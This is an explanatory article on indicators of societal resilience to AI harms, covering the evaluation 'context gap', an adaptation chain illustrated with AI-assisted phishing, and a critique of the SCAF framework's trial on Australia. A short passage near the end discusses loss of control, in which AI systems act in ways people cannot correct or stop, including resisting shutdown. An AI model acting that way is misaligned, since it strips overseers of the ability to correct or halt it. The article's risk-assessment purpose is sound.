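# Indicators of a society's capacity to absorb the risks of advanced AI

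## What societal capacity is and how AI harm reaches a society

In the study of AI risk, societal capacity means the ability of a country or other community to withstand harm from AI systems. It includes hospitals with spare beds, companies that patch their software, unemployment insurance, trustworthy news, and public offices that keep working in an emergency. Researchers who try to measure it take most of their methods from disaster planners, who have long tried to predict which places a flood or an epidemic will hurt most. The papers that set out the basic ideas for applying these methods to AI date from 2023 to 2025.

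Suppose a developer releases the same AI model in two countries at the same time, and criminals in both use it to write ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. In the first country, hospitals keep offline copies of their records, a national team helps victims within hours, and staff know how to work on paper for a week. In the second, hospitals run old software, store backups on the same network as the originals, and have no outside help. The first country loses some money, while hospitals in the second cancel operations and patients may die.

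Before the release, the developer will probably have run a model evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A cyber evaluation might show that the model completes a certain share of hacking tasks in a laboratory, and that share is the same for both countries. But risk depends on the likelihood of a harmful event and the severity of its consequences, and the model's ability only partly determines each. Even a harder test, run more often, would not show whether a hospital has backups. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), who introduced a scheme of country indicators known as SCAF in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, therefore credit such evaluations with only "limited predictive power".

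Harm that nobody intends varies between countries in the same way. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of 15 language models on human-rights situations, the models tended to treat police and courts as neutral arbiters of justice. Advising a frightened person to go to the police is sound where that is true, but under an authoritarian government it can send a vulnerable user to the people who threaten them. In the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants similarly agreed that a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than the same robot spilling water in the house of someone who needs assistance.

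Estonia gives some idea of what the better-defended country might look like. It absorbed a national-scale cyberattack in 2007, and in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026) describe the doctrine that grew out of it. They want the country to choose in advance which functions must not fail, and to ensure that no single incident is decisive, because they do not expect to keep every attacker out. Several of them are the officials responsible for the policy, so their account is better evidence of what Estonia intends than of how well the policy works.

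### Terms

A *hazard* is a harmful event or the capability behind it, such as the AI-assisted ransomware campaign against hospitals in the example. *Exposure* is who and what the hazard can reach. Ransomware can reach a hospital with networked records but not a village clinic that keeps its records on paper, so exposure can rise with wealth.

*Vulnerability* refers to the background conditions that make a society more likely to suffer from a given hazard, such as unpatched hospital software, poverty or a weak state. *Coping capacity* is the resources and systems used to respond to a shock and restore services in its immediate aftermath, such as an incident-response team or a set of offline backups. *Adaptive capacity* consists of policies and other measures that reduce or prepare for a risk over the medium and long term, such as a security standard that every hospital must meet, or a degree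 programme that trains more people to defend networks against AI-assisted attack. *Transformative capacity* is the ability to make lasting changes to institutions or systems rather than repair them, as when a health service rewrites its old code and hands routine network monitoring to defensive AI. Gandhi and colleagues count transformative capacity as part of adaptive capacity.

*Societal resilience* is the umbrella term: the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms.

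These categories can overlap. An understaffed emergency ward is both a background condition and a shortage of coping capacity. Gandhi and colleagues considered separating the two by defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response at all, but they dropped the idea because it would be hard to put into practice.

The idea of resilience also contains conflicting aims. Coping means preserving a system and returning it to its earlier state, while adaptation and transformation may require that it never return to that state. A hospital that restores its computers from backup within a day of an attack has coped well, but it is running the same software that let the attackers in. A measure of recovery speed would still rate it above a neighbour that stayed offline for a month to replace its system. Gandhi and colleagues point out that this problem is more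 serious for AI than for floods, because AI also supplies some of the defences against the threats it adds to. A country that restores everything to its state before AI loses those defences.

Researchers cannot observe coping capacity directly, so they use *indicators*, measurable quantities that stand in for a condition. They define the condition and explain why it should matter to the outcome before choosing the quantity. For example, Gandhi and colleagues suggest using the number of GitHub users in a country as an indicator of its supply of cybersecurity professionals. GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code.

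*Construct validity* is the degree to which an indicator measures the condition it is meant to measure. The suggested GitHub count includes students and web designers, and it misses security staff whose employers keep all their code in-house. If it mostly tracks the size of a country's software industry, it has poor construct validity as a measure of cyber defenders. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score made before a shock forecasts how badly the society fares in it. Researchers could test this by scoring countries on hospital cyber readiness and, after a wave of AI-assisted ransomware, checking whether the low scorers lost more days of treatment. An indicator can do well on one kind of validity and badly on the other. National income might forecast losses quite well without measuring cyber defence, and an accurate survey of hospital backups might fail to forecast losses if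 attackers target the power supply.

### The context gap

For a long time, hardly anyone tested for the conditions in which AI is deployed, although developers did not always ignore them. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, documented this and divided safety tests into three layers. Capability tests cover the system by itself, including its outputs, training data and filters. Human-interaction tests cover what happens when people use it. Systemic-impact tests cover its effects on the surrounding society, economy and natural environment.

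Their example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. At the second layer, whether anyone believes those statements depends on who reads them and whether the application labels synthetic content. Whether they damage public knowledge depends on the norms people follow in sharing information and on whether the country has fact-checking institutions that the public treats as authoritative. The same model could do serious damage in a country without such institutions and very little in one that has them.

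Weidinger and colleagues then collected the evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023. Most evaluated the capability layer. Few tested human interaction or systemic impact, a shortage they called the "context gap". They did not consider the collection complete, though an omission or two would hardly change the pattern. They thought the shortage was probably due in part to the example developers set when they announced large systems, because the evaluations they disclosed then dealt mainly with capability. They also compared capability testing with an older style of safety engineering, in which engineers who handled hazardous materials in tightly constrained processes checked each component for failure and added up the results. That method works in a closed process but much less well when software and people can interact in ways no one has listed.

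The gap has not obviously closed since. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, along with 248 later sources, mostly from outside evaluators. Developers' reporting on social impact was sparse, often superficial, and declining in some areas (bias and environmental cost). The study covered only properties that a developer can assess without knowing where the model will be used, and excluded effects on society, which are harder to assess.

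Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving AI and children. Harm was associated more often with misuse and failures of deployment and governance than with defects in the model. In one case from 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The detector's mistake was ordinary, but it became serious because the procedure put no human check between the alarm and the armed response. The study depends on what reporters chose to cover, and two coders agreed only moderately on which failure was to blame, so Jiao and colleagues call the findings about failures provisional.

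Harm at the level of a whole society is also the least documented. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risk disclosures that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of social system harms. One incident the filings missed was a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Companies must disclose what would matter to an investor, and social system harms mostly did not. The 2% figure therefore reflects what companies have reason to disclose, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such harm occurs.

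### From development to impact

Measuring a society's defences requires an account of what they defend against and the order in which things go wrong. Later work has mostly built on the account in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). They observe that most efforts to reduce the risks of more advanced AI systems focus on the systems themselves, through what developers build, who gets access and which requests a model refuses. They expect this to work less well over time. Training a model to a given level keeps getting cheaper, so more actors can do it (GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that). People with access to a model can often remove its safeguards. Restrictions also block good uses along with bad ones. For example, removing a model's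 knowledge of virology makes it less useful to medical students.

Alongside those efforts, they propose *adaptation*, which means reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. They compare it to building flood defences in climate policy, which is a separate job from cutting emissions.

The chain has five links. In *development*, someone builds a system with some capability. In *diffusion*, the system becomes available to various users. In *use*, somebody operates it in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident. *Initial harm* is the first harmful event that results, and *impact* is the further damage that follows, in lives, money or national security.

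Bernardi and colleagues use the example of spear phishing, a fraud in which the attacker writes a deceptive message tailored to one recipient. A developer builds a general-purpose model that writes convincing prose, and the model becomes widely available. A cybercriminal uses it to automate tailored messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when an employee falls for a message and the criminal gets into sensitive files. The criminal then sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses. The eventual impact is more deaths in some future conflict.

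Interventions at the first two links change the AI system or people's access to it. Adaptation is possible at the other three links, and it takes a different form at each.

*Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile. The manufacturer could make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find, and the state could punish offenders. Punishment counts as avoidance even though it follows a crime, because its value lies in discouraging future criminals before they act.

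*Defence* lowers the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. The company can train staff to recognise phishing, install tools that flag suspicious mail, and restrict the most sensitive files to a few people, who each need a colleague's approval to open them.

*Remedy* limits the impact of the break-in once it has happened. The company might keep false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what he has stolen. Governments could reduce the incentives for staff with the relevant know-how to work for the foreign state, since stolen plans are often of little use without people who understand them. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language essay by one of the same researchers, uses the example of a financial scam, where the remedy is insurance or compensation that returns some or all of a victim's money. In principle, a good enough remedy could reduce the final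 impact to nothing even though the harm occurred.

The scheme also covers cases where no one intends harm. In one, institutions hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems seem efficient. The initial harm is that AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale, with no person able to oversee them. Limits on automation in certain sectors count as avoidance, a requirement for human sign-off as defence, and the power to remove a harmful AI decision-maker as remedy. The boundaries between links are partly a matter of choice, and Bernardi and colleagues advise choosing the harm of interest first and arranging the other links around it. They offer these interventions as aids to brainstorming and make no claim about their merits. The chain is useful for mapping possible interventions, but it is not evidence that any of them, such as phishing training, works.

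Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle of three steps: identify and assess the risks, do the same for possible responses, then carry out the chosen responses and measure how well they work. They use "resilience" for the capacity to keep this cycle going, which is narrower than the umbrella definition above. They expect trouble at the third step, because people have to agree on what the problem is, institutions need money and skill, and some responses need several governments to act together. Societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after these were widely understood. They adapted better to the dangers of driving. According to the same essay, road deaths began to fall around 1970 thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving, even though the number of vehicles kept growing.

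### What to measure at each link

The chain also suggests where to measure, because it separates the points at which harm can stop. Bernardi and colleagues list kinds of information worth gathering: reports of large training runs before a system exists, evaluations before its release, data on where and how people use it afterwards, and records of incidents. The measures in the table below extend that list to the phishing case, but they are illustrations, not a tested set.

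| Link | In the phishing case | Type of intervention | Something to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A model learns to write persuasive personal messages | Change what developers build | Results of model evaluations |
| Diffusion | Criminals obtain the model | Limit or stage access | Number of users; whether anyone can download the model |
| Use | A criminal sends tailored messages | Avoidance | Ease of finding staff contact details; prosecutions per reported fraud |
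| Initial harm | An employee is deceived and the criminal gets in | Defence | Share of staff who fall for a simulated message; share of accounts that need a second proof of identity |
| Impact | The criminal sells or exploits what he took | Remedy | Days until the company notices; share of losses that victims recover |

Only the last three rows describe the society. Some simple arithmetic shows why they matter so much. Write the expected loss in a country as

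expected loss = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × average loss per success.

Avoidance lowers the number of attempts, defence lowers the share that succeed, and remedy lowers the average cost of each success. Suppose, with invented figures, that two countries each face 1,000 attempts. In the first, 2% succeed at an average cost of $50,000, for a total of $1 million. In the second, 10% succeed at an average cost of $500,000, for a total of $50 million. If a better model then doubles the attackers' success rate in both countries, the first loses an extra $1 million and the second an extra $50 million. Evaluators could have detected the model's improvement before its release, but they could not have known whether it would cost a given country $1 million or $50 million.

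In practice, a change in one factor can change the others. Criminals prefer easy targets, so a country with weak defences will probably face more attempts and lose more to each. Victims often do not report these crimes, so the number of attempts is uncertain. Multiplying three separately measured indicators would then understate the gap between the two countries, perhaps by a lot.

### Resilience in the international reports

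The fullest official treatment of the subject so far is a section of the second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report defines societal resilience as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. It groups measures under these four abilities, following the timing of a shock, while Bernardi and colleagues organise theirs by its causes, but much of the content is the same.

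Requiring a second proof of identity at login helps an organisation resist AI-enabled cyberattacks. Splitting its network into sealed compartments helps it absorb an attack by isolating the infected machines while the others keep working. Offline backups let it recover without paying a ransom, and incident reporting helps it adapt. The corresponding measures for biological attacks are screening orders for synthetic DNA, early detection networks, stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics, and stronger international rules. For labour markets, they include monitoring which occupations are at risk, unemployment insurance, retraining and lifelong learning. Bengio and colleagues note that the categories overlap, and that weakness in one system can undo strength in another. For example, an indicator of airport readiness would have missed the flight delays after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012.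 The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because the roads and railways were not working and airline staff could not get in.

They call this activity "uneven and largely untested". Response protocols for cyber incidents are relatively mature, while algorithms that detect AI-generated content are at an early stage. For most measures, there is little concrete evidence that they work against AI risks in particular. The examples for biological, cyber and media risks come from experience with hazards that did not involve AI, so the case for them rests on analogy. The analogy is often reasonable, since a backup restores files whether a person or an AI wrote the malware. It is weaker for media literacy classes, which were designed when fakes were expensive to make.

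Funders have begun to support work on resilience to AI, but the total is hard to estimate. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to several causes, including technical work on AI resilience, but gave no separate figure for that work. Anthropic committed $10 million to research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects, and the UK's AI Security Institute committed up to £4 million in grants. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

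Bengio and colleagues identify two main gaps in the evidence. The first is which risks from general-purpose AI are likely or serious, especially those from unexpected failures when AI systems interact with financial, educational or health systems. The second is whether resilience measures work, which is harder to establish while the first gap remains because no one can design a targeted measure for an unspecified harm. They add that knowing a society's baseline characteristics, such as its digital infrastructure, technological literacy and institutional capacity, can help in designing and evaluating measures, which is the practical argument for indicators. The cross-country data they reproduce on this point come from a World Economic Forum survey that asked 409 people in 57 countries how prepared they thought their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. These data record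 the opinions of about seven people per country on average.

In July 2026 a second international group made societal resilience a research priority. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) followed a May meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries. The 2025 edition covered three areas of research: assessing risks, developing safe systems, and controlling them after deployment. The group added resilience as a fourth because, it argues, a growing number of incidents shows that prevention is not enough. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months, and nobody can recall them after release. The research goals include better incident reporting, AI tools that favour defenders, and institutions that recover more readily from disruption. The document covers only technical research,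 and its contributors did not all agree on how to rank the priorities. They observe that resilience improves with practice and that AI offers few chances to practise, so they want researchers to use the current wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks to prepare for the next.

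## The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework and its trial on Australia

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (SCAF) is a method for judging how well a country would withstand harm from advanced AI, using statistics that mostly exist already. Milan Gandhi of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Peter Cihon, then at GitHub, contributed equally to it. Their co-authors were Owen Larter, then at Microsoft, and Rebecca Anselmetti of the UK AI Security Institute. All four wrote in a personal capacity. They presented the idea at a 2025 workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and released the full paper that September.

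Gandhi and colleagues intended SCAF mainly for AI developers, who could use it to see which countries are poorly prepared for a new model, and governments, who could use it to decide what to strengthen first. Both need the assessment before a shock, when there are few past cases from which to learn what protects a country. Disaster planners often have the same problem, and SCAF draws on guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and on reviews of community resilience by NIST, the US standards agency.

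### From concepts to indicators

An assessment of this kind has two steps. The first is concept definition, in which the researcher states the outcome of interest, works out how the shock would cause harm, and names the conditions expected to increase or reduce that harm. For example, criminals might plan a chemical attack with the help of an AI model, buy the ingredients, and release the agent in a crowded place, sending hundreds of patients to hospital within hours. The relevant conditions would include control over chemical sales, a way to warn the public, and enough treatment capacity.

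The second step is to choose a measure for each condition. Treatment capacity, for example, might be measured by hospital beds per 1,000 people. If no statistic exists, an assessor could survey local officials or ask a specialist, and SCAF allows any mix of these methods. The result could be a total score or a label such as "high readiness".

In their trial, Gandhi and colleagues went further with the second step than with the first. They call their choice of indicators indicative only and leave its justification to later work. They cite earlier research for nearly all the vulnerability indicators, much of it on pandemics, terrorism or the strength of states, but almost none for the coping and adaptive indicators. For example, they neither argue nor cite evidence that a country with more qualified specialists in chemical defence would lose fewer people in an attack, though this sounds plausible.

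### The categories and a rejected definition

SCAF sorts its indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Gandhi and colleagues' earlier workshop abstract used vulnerability, resilience capital and transformation potential. *Capital* is a term from development studies for the assets that people can draw on in trouble, including skills, savings, social ties, buildings, natural resources and political influence. The published categories group assets by when they help rather than by type. An emergency nurse, who would have been human capital in the earlier version, now counts towards coping capacity because she treats people in the first days of a crisis, while the programme that trains her successors counts towards adaptive capacity. This grouping is probably more useful to a government, which can see whether it lacks immediate help or long-term preparation.

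Because SCAF now includes transformation in adaptive capacity, a country with ordinary plans and standards can look strong on adaptive capacity without having made lasting changes to any system. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri et al., 2026), which adapts SCAF to companies, keeps this arrangement, partly because the line between adapting and transforming often depends on an arbitrary guess about how much a technology will change.

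Gandhi and colleagues rejected a stricter definition of vulnerability, which counts only the harm that would follow without any meaningful response. If a toxin made 10,000 people ill, vulnerability under this definition would be the number who would die if no ambulance came, no ward opened and no official issued a warning. That number would depend on people's age, their general health and how closely they live together, but not on hospitals.

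They had good reason to find this impractical. Every country responds to a disaster somehow, so the records contain only the deaths that the response failed to prevent. A researcher would have to model the deaths it did prevent, and decide whether a nurse working her normal shift counts as a "meaningful" response. The definition they kept needs only published statistics, but it puts hospital beds under vulnerability and emergency services under coping capacity, although both serve the same patients. Anyone who later adds the categories together could count the health system twice.

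### What the prototype would measure

The trial covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* had highlighted these risks, and AI companies had already set capability thresholds for them. These thresholds are levels of model ability at which a company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. The prototype lists about 45 indicators, roughly half of them under adaptive capacity.

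For chemical and biological attacks, the vulnerability indicators cover the capacity of the health system, the health of the population (with infant mortality as a stand-in), crowding and mass gatherings, active extremist groups, and the weapons materials and expertise available in the country. Extremist groups and weapons materials make an attack more likely, so they arguably measure the hazard rather than the society's vulnerability to it. For cyberattacks, the indicators are reliance on digital services, such as the share of people who bank online, and the number and severity of past attacks. Several more indicators apply to both risks: national income, extreme poverty, tax revenue as a share of the economy, control of territory, an impartial civil service, democracy and peace. A rich country can count as less vulnerable because of its income but more vulnerable because it relies heavily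 on digital services.

Coping capacity for a chemical or biological attack includes emergency plans, ambulance and crisis services, disease surveillance, standards for protective equipment, stockpiles of treatments, and trained responders. For a cyberattack, it includes a system for tracking incidents and coordinating the response, the number of security professionals, and the rate at which organisations install security patches. Of these, patching is perhaps the most clearly connected to AI-assisted hacking, because organisations that are slow to patch are most at risk from a model that can quickly find known flaws.

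Under adaptive capacity, the most specific indicator for biological risk is whether companies screen orders for synthetic DNA to catch customers trying to buy the genetic sequence of a dangerous organism. Others are long-term health planning, sharing of threat information, and how well citizens have prepared. The cyber indicators include the supply of future security workers, products that are secure by design, rules for critical infrastructure such as the EU's NIS-2 directive, and public understanding of AI and basic online security. Almost all the examples of transformative capacity involve AI, such as early warning of outbreaks and tools that find and repair software flaws at scale, so they would barely capture a reform that permanently changed an institution without using AI.

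### Australia's results

The authors chose Australia because they knew its AI policy well and expected to find public data. Australia has no general binding law on AI and does not build frontier models. The table gives the main figures they collected.

| Category | Measure | Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.50 | OECD average 4.6 |
| Vulnerability | Infant deaths per 1,000 live births | 3.2 | OECD average 4.0 |
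| Vulnerability | Political and security risk* | 80.1% | 31st in the world |
| Vulnerability | Businesses with 10 or more employees that had a cyber incident | 30.5% | OECD average 19.53% |
| Vulnerability | Internet penetration | 97.1% | None |
| Coping | Emergency preparedness and response planning* | 66.7% | 15th |
| Coping | Disease surveillance and reporting in real time* | 100% | 1st |
| Coping | Health supply chain, including stockpiles* | 61.1% | 15th |
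| Coping | Queensland hospitals that held chemical or biological training in the past year | 2 of 6 | None |
| Coping | Developers on GitHub | 1.8 million | 19th |
| Adaptive | Dual-use research and responsible science* | 50% | 2nd |
| Adaptive | Businesses with measures against cyber threats | 70% | None |
| Adaptive | Government entities that met required cyber practices | 15% | None |
| Adaptive | Global Cybersecurity Index | Top tier | None |

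The rows with an asterisk come from the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics. A higher score is always better, even for political and security risk.

Gandhi and colleagues use these figures and some descriptive material to suggest that Australia could improve in four areas: stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies; screening of chemical and biological purchases, and preparedness training; the government's compliance with good cyber practice; and its cyber workforce.

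The case for screening is the strongest because Australia did not require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, a gap in the rules that is clear without a ranking. The evidence on training is thinner but also suggests a gap. It includes the Queensland survey and the trial's finding that the health command of the armed forces ran no course on chemical and biological defence between 2012 and 2019.

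On stockpiles, the trial relies on the supply-chain score and on two specialists who thought Australia's reserves "generally too small". In GHS Index's *Australia* (2021), the country profile behind many of these numbers, Australia scores 0 out of 100 for deploying medical countermeasures and personnel. The SCAF table leaves out this starker figure. However, the average for all countries is only 10.3, so a zero is not unusual.

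Little evidence supports the suggestion about the cyber workforce. The only workforce figure in the table is the count of GitHub developers, on which Australia ranks 19th in the world. The authors explain the suggestion by citing the 15% of entities that meet core security requirements, the same figure on which another of the four suggestions effectively rests. Entities that fall short may lack staff, or they may have old equipment or other priorities.

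### Scores without a baseline

Gandhi and colleagues say the main practical difficulty in the trial was the lack of a baseline. They had not said what a resilient country would look like or collected the same data for other countries. Many of the figures are scores from existing indices, which mostly show how Australia compares with other countries.

Australia's scores and ranks in the table suggest different weaknesses. It scores 80.1% on political and security risk and 50% on dual-use research, which makes research oversight look like the weaker area, but it ranks 31st on the first and 2nd on the second. Neither the scores nor the ranks show whether Australia's capacity is adequate for the risks of advanced AI, which is what SCAF is meant to assess. Even the second-best oversight of dangerous research in the world might be inadequate if AI makes such research much easier to misuse.

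Two measures of the same condition can also disagree. Australia has little more than half the OECD average number of hospital beds, but it ranks 5th in the world on the Global Health Security Index's measure of health capacity, with a score of 72.2%. Part of the gap in beds may come from differences in what is counted as a bed, since the figures come from different agencies and years. A country can also run its hospitals well with fewer beds by sending patients home sooner, though this may not be enough when hundreds of people arrive at once. An assessor cannot decide which measure to rely on without specifying the kind of attack the beds are for.

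The trial did not produce a total score or an overall label. This was sensible, because the indicators had no agreed weights and many had no data. But it means the trial cannot rank Australia against another country, or even establish whether Australia is better prepared for cyberattacks than for biological attacks.

### The 15% figure

The sharpest contrast in the results is that Australia is in the top tier of the Global Cybersecurity Index, but only 15% of its government entities met required practices. This is partly because of how the 15% came about and partly because the index does little to separate rich countries. In *New perspectives on measuring cybersecurity*, Lange, Lesher and Benoit (2024) found that OECD members averaged 91.2 out of 100 in the index's 2020 edition.

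That number comes from *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* (2024), a report by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the agency responsible for the government's cyber security. ASD surveyed federal entities, and 94% responded. It grades each entity from 0 to 3 on eight protective measures, including patching, backups and a second proof of identity at login. An entity's overall level is its lowest grade on any of the eight. Only 15% of entities reached Level 2 on all eight measures, but more than half reached it on each of three measures taken separately. Level 2 was compulsory for about 100 of the 190 entities, so many of the 85% that fell short were not required to reach it.

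The figure can also change when the entities' defences do not. It was 25% in 2023 and fell to 15% after ASD made Level 2 harder to reach in response to new methods of attack. ASD thinks the stricter standard may account for the fall. The figure has since risen to 22%, according to ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025). An entity that changed nothing in late 2023 could have dropped a level. That drop would be right in one sense, because its defences had become less adequate against current attackers, but the figure is a poor guide to progress unless the reader knows when the standard changed.

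The same survey could make the Australian government look well or badly prepared, depending on which figure is used. In 2024, 86% of entities had a plan for responding to a cyber incident, which fits SCAF's description of coping capacity. A written plan is weaker evidence than a working control, however, so the indicator used in the trial may well be the better one. The survey also had data on patching, which is an indicator in the prototype but has no figure in the Australian table.

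### Reported incidents

Australian businesses reported far more cyber incidents than the OECD average, which SCAF classifies as an indicator of vulnerability. The high figure may mean that their defences are poor, but it may also mean that they are good at noticing attacks, since businesses can only report attacks they detect.

The OECD paper by Lange and colleagues, which SCAF cites for this indicator, provides evidence for the second possibility. They examined European survey data for 2021, grouped by country and firm size. Where the share of firms that controlled access to their networks was one percentage point higher, the share that reported an incident was 0.43 points higher. The reason may be that firms buy protection after an attack, or that firms that depend more on computers have both more protection and more incidents. Lange and colleagues doubted that the first explanation was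 enough, and adjusting for how digital the firms were reduced the link only slightly, to 0.36.

They then controlled for whether firms had their own security staff. The link with access control fell to 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance, while firms with in-house staff reported markedly more incidents. Most likely, specialists can recognise incidents when answering a survey, while respondents at other firms don't know about the incidents their firms have had. The analysis used only 92 groups of firms and cannot prove this, but it casts doubt on the Australian comparison. Lange and colleagues advise great care with incident data and have more confidence in data on firms' protective measures.

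By that advice, the 70% of Australian businesses with protective measures is a better indicator than the 30.5% with incidents. The two SCAF rows are not directly comparable, however, because they cover different businesses. The 70% comes from the Australian Bureau of Statistics survey *Characteristics of Australian Business* (2023) and covers businesses of every size, while the 30.5% covers only those with ten or more people. Among businesses of every size, 22% had an incident.

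SCAF also reports that publicly known software vulnerabilities rose by 31% in 2023. Such a rise can mean that programmers are writing worse code or that researchers are looking harder for flaws, as Lange and colleagues point out about vulnerability databases in general. The flaws are also in products that people use worldwide, so the same 31% could appear in an assessment of any country.

### Old, repeated and machine-made scores

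Much of the data was several years old when SCAF appeared. The Global Health Security Index scores date from 2021 and the business survey from 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT. ABS's *Characteristics of Australian Business* (2026) found that cyber security had hardly changed by 2024–25, when 21% of businesses had an incident and 28% had no protective measures, down from 30%. Over the same period, the share of businesses that used AI rose from 1% to 12%. The old figure for protective measures was therefore still roughly right, but one for exposure to AI would have been badly wrong. Even recent figures for AI use depend on the question asked. Gandhi and colleagues give a figure of 44% for small and medium firms in April 2025, but this includes firms that only intended to use AI.

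The table lists Australia's 100% score for risk communication twice, once under coping capacity and once under adaptive capacity, where it stands for how well citizens have prepared. The GHS Index (2021) places risk communication under rapid response, which fits coping capacity. It is harder to justify as a measure of how prepared citizens are, because a health ministry can issue excellent warnings to people who have no supplies at home. The repetition matters little without a total score, but in a total it would raise Australia's result twice for one achievement.

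Another grade, a B−, came from Anthropic's language model Claude, which assessed Australia's 2018 plan for health emergencies caused by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents against a NATO standard. The table includes no marking scheme and no grade for any other country's plan. Using a model to read long policy documents is reasonable and could make assessing many countries much cheaper. But to trust the grade, a reader would want to know whether Claude gives the same one when asked again and whether a specialist in emergency medicine would agree.

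The table has no rows for some things that the paper treats as important. One is Australians' heavy dependence on foreign technology companies. In 2021 Facebook blocked Australian news for eight days and disrupted public health messages during the pandemic, and in 2024 a faulty update from the American security firm CrowdStrike stopped banks, airlines and police systems. The table measures digital reliance by the share of people online, 97.1%, which doesn't show how many suppliers the country relies on.

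### The authors' limits and the omission of loss of control

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe SCAF as a preliminary input to wider risk assessment. It captures a country at one moment, although resilience keeps changing, and it assumes that conditions visible today can help prevent harm later. There are many possible indicators, they may go out of date, and nobody knows how much weight each deserves or how they affect one another. Some parts of resilience, such as a community's attitude to risk, vary between cultures and are hard to quantify. The researchers looked for a cybersecurity index that published useful detailed scores, as the health index does, but found none.

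The SCAF paper also calls for the framework to cover more risks, including emotional dependence on AI, loss of skills through overuse, and AI failures in financial markets. Each addition would need evidence that the risk is likely and serious, current data on the country, and some knowledge of how the harm occurs.

The most conspicuous omission is loss of control, in which AI systems act on their own in ways that people cannot correct or stop. Some developers' safety policies cover it. Gandhi and colleagues considered a category for it but decided that the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity "remain underdeveloped". The difficulty arises in the first of their two steps. An assessor can picture the patients a chemical attack would produce and count the hospital beds available for them. It is much less clear what a country would need to cope with an AI system that resists shutdown,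 or which public body would be in charge. Gandhi and colleagues mention early work on human oversight, on how AI companies use their own models internally, and on emergency response, and they expect to draw on it as it matures. Within a year, Simons and colleagues found the definitions good enough to assess companies that deploy AI agents. A company can at least say whether it is able to halt its own agents, which is a narrower question than whether a country could cope if the company failed to do so.

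### Who decides which harms count

Before assessing capacities such as the supply of hospital beds, someone has to decide which harms to consider, for example by including biological attacks but not the loss of a minority language. Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* that this is a value judgement, and that AI developers are badly placed to make it. They criticise taxonomies that sort the possible social impacts of AI into types, because these lists encourage readers to treat impacts as separate items that can be compared and traded against each other, with the developer deciding the trade-offs.

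They object to this for three reasons. Impacts depend on the particular application and setting, so no list can be complete and predictions are hard to check. Some impacts can't be measured on a common scale. And whoever chooses the list exercises power, because once an evaluation becomes standard, everyone tends to adopt its priorities.

Berman and colleagues' main example is language models that cover many languages. A developer may see a gap in performance between English and an Indigenous language as a harm, and collect more language data to close it. Some Aboriginal and Māori communities care more about keeping control of their language and passing it on to their children. Better performance would then sacrifice something they value more, and no technical test can settle how to weigh one against the other. Berman and colleagues conclude that the community needs to lead the decision.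 They would put governance first, with governments or affected groups monitoring systems in use, and treat taxonomies as one input to that process.

Gandhi and colleagues reply that SCAF is neither a taxonomy nor a complete list of impacts, but they accept that the criticism could apply to it. They propose that affected communities help decide which risks to include and prioritize, and they say that SCAF's legitimacy depends on this. The first part of their reply has some merit, because SCAF starts from what would protect a society, which is closer to what Berman and colleagues want than another list of things a model might do. The Australian trial also has no total score, so it does not yet trade one harm against another.

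However, the trial did little to put the second part into practice. Its two risks came from an expert report and from the safety policies of AI developers, so experts and companies had largely chosen the risks already. National averages also hide differences between communities. The figure of 2.50 hospital beds per 1,000 people, for example, doesn't show that a remote Aboriginal community may be many hours from the nearest ward.

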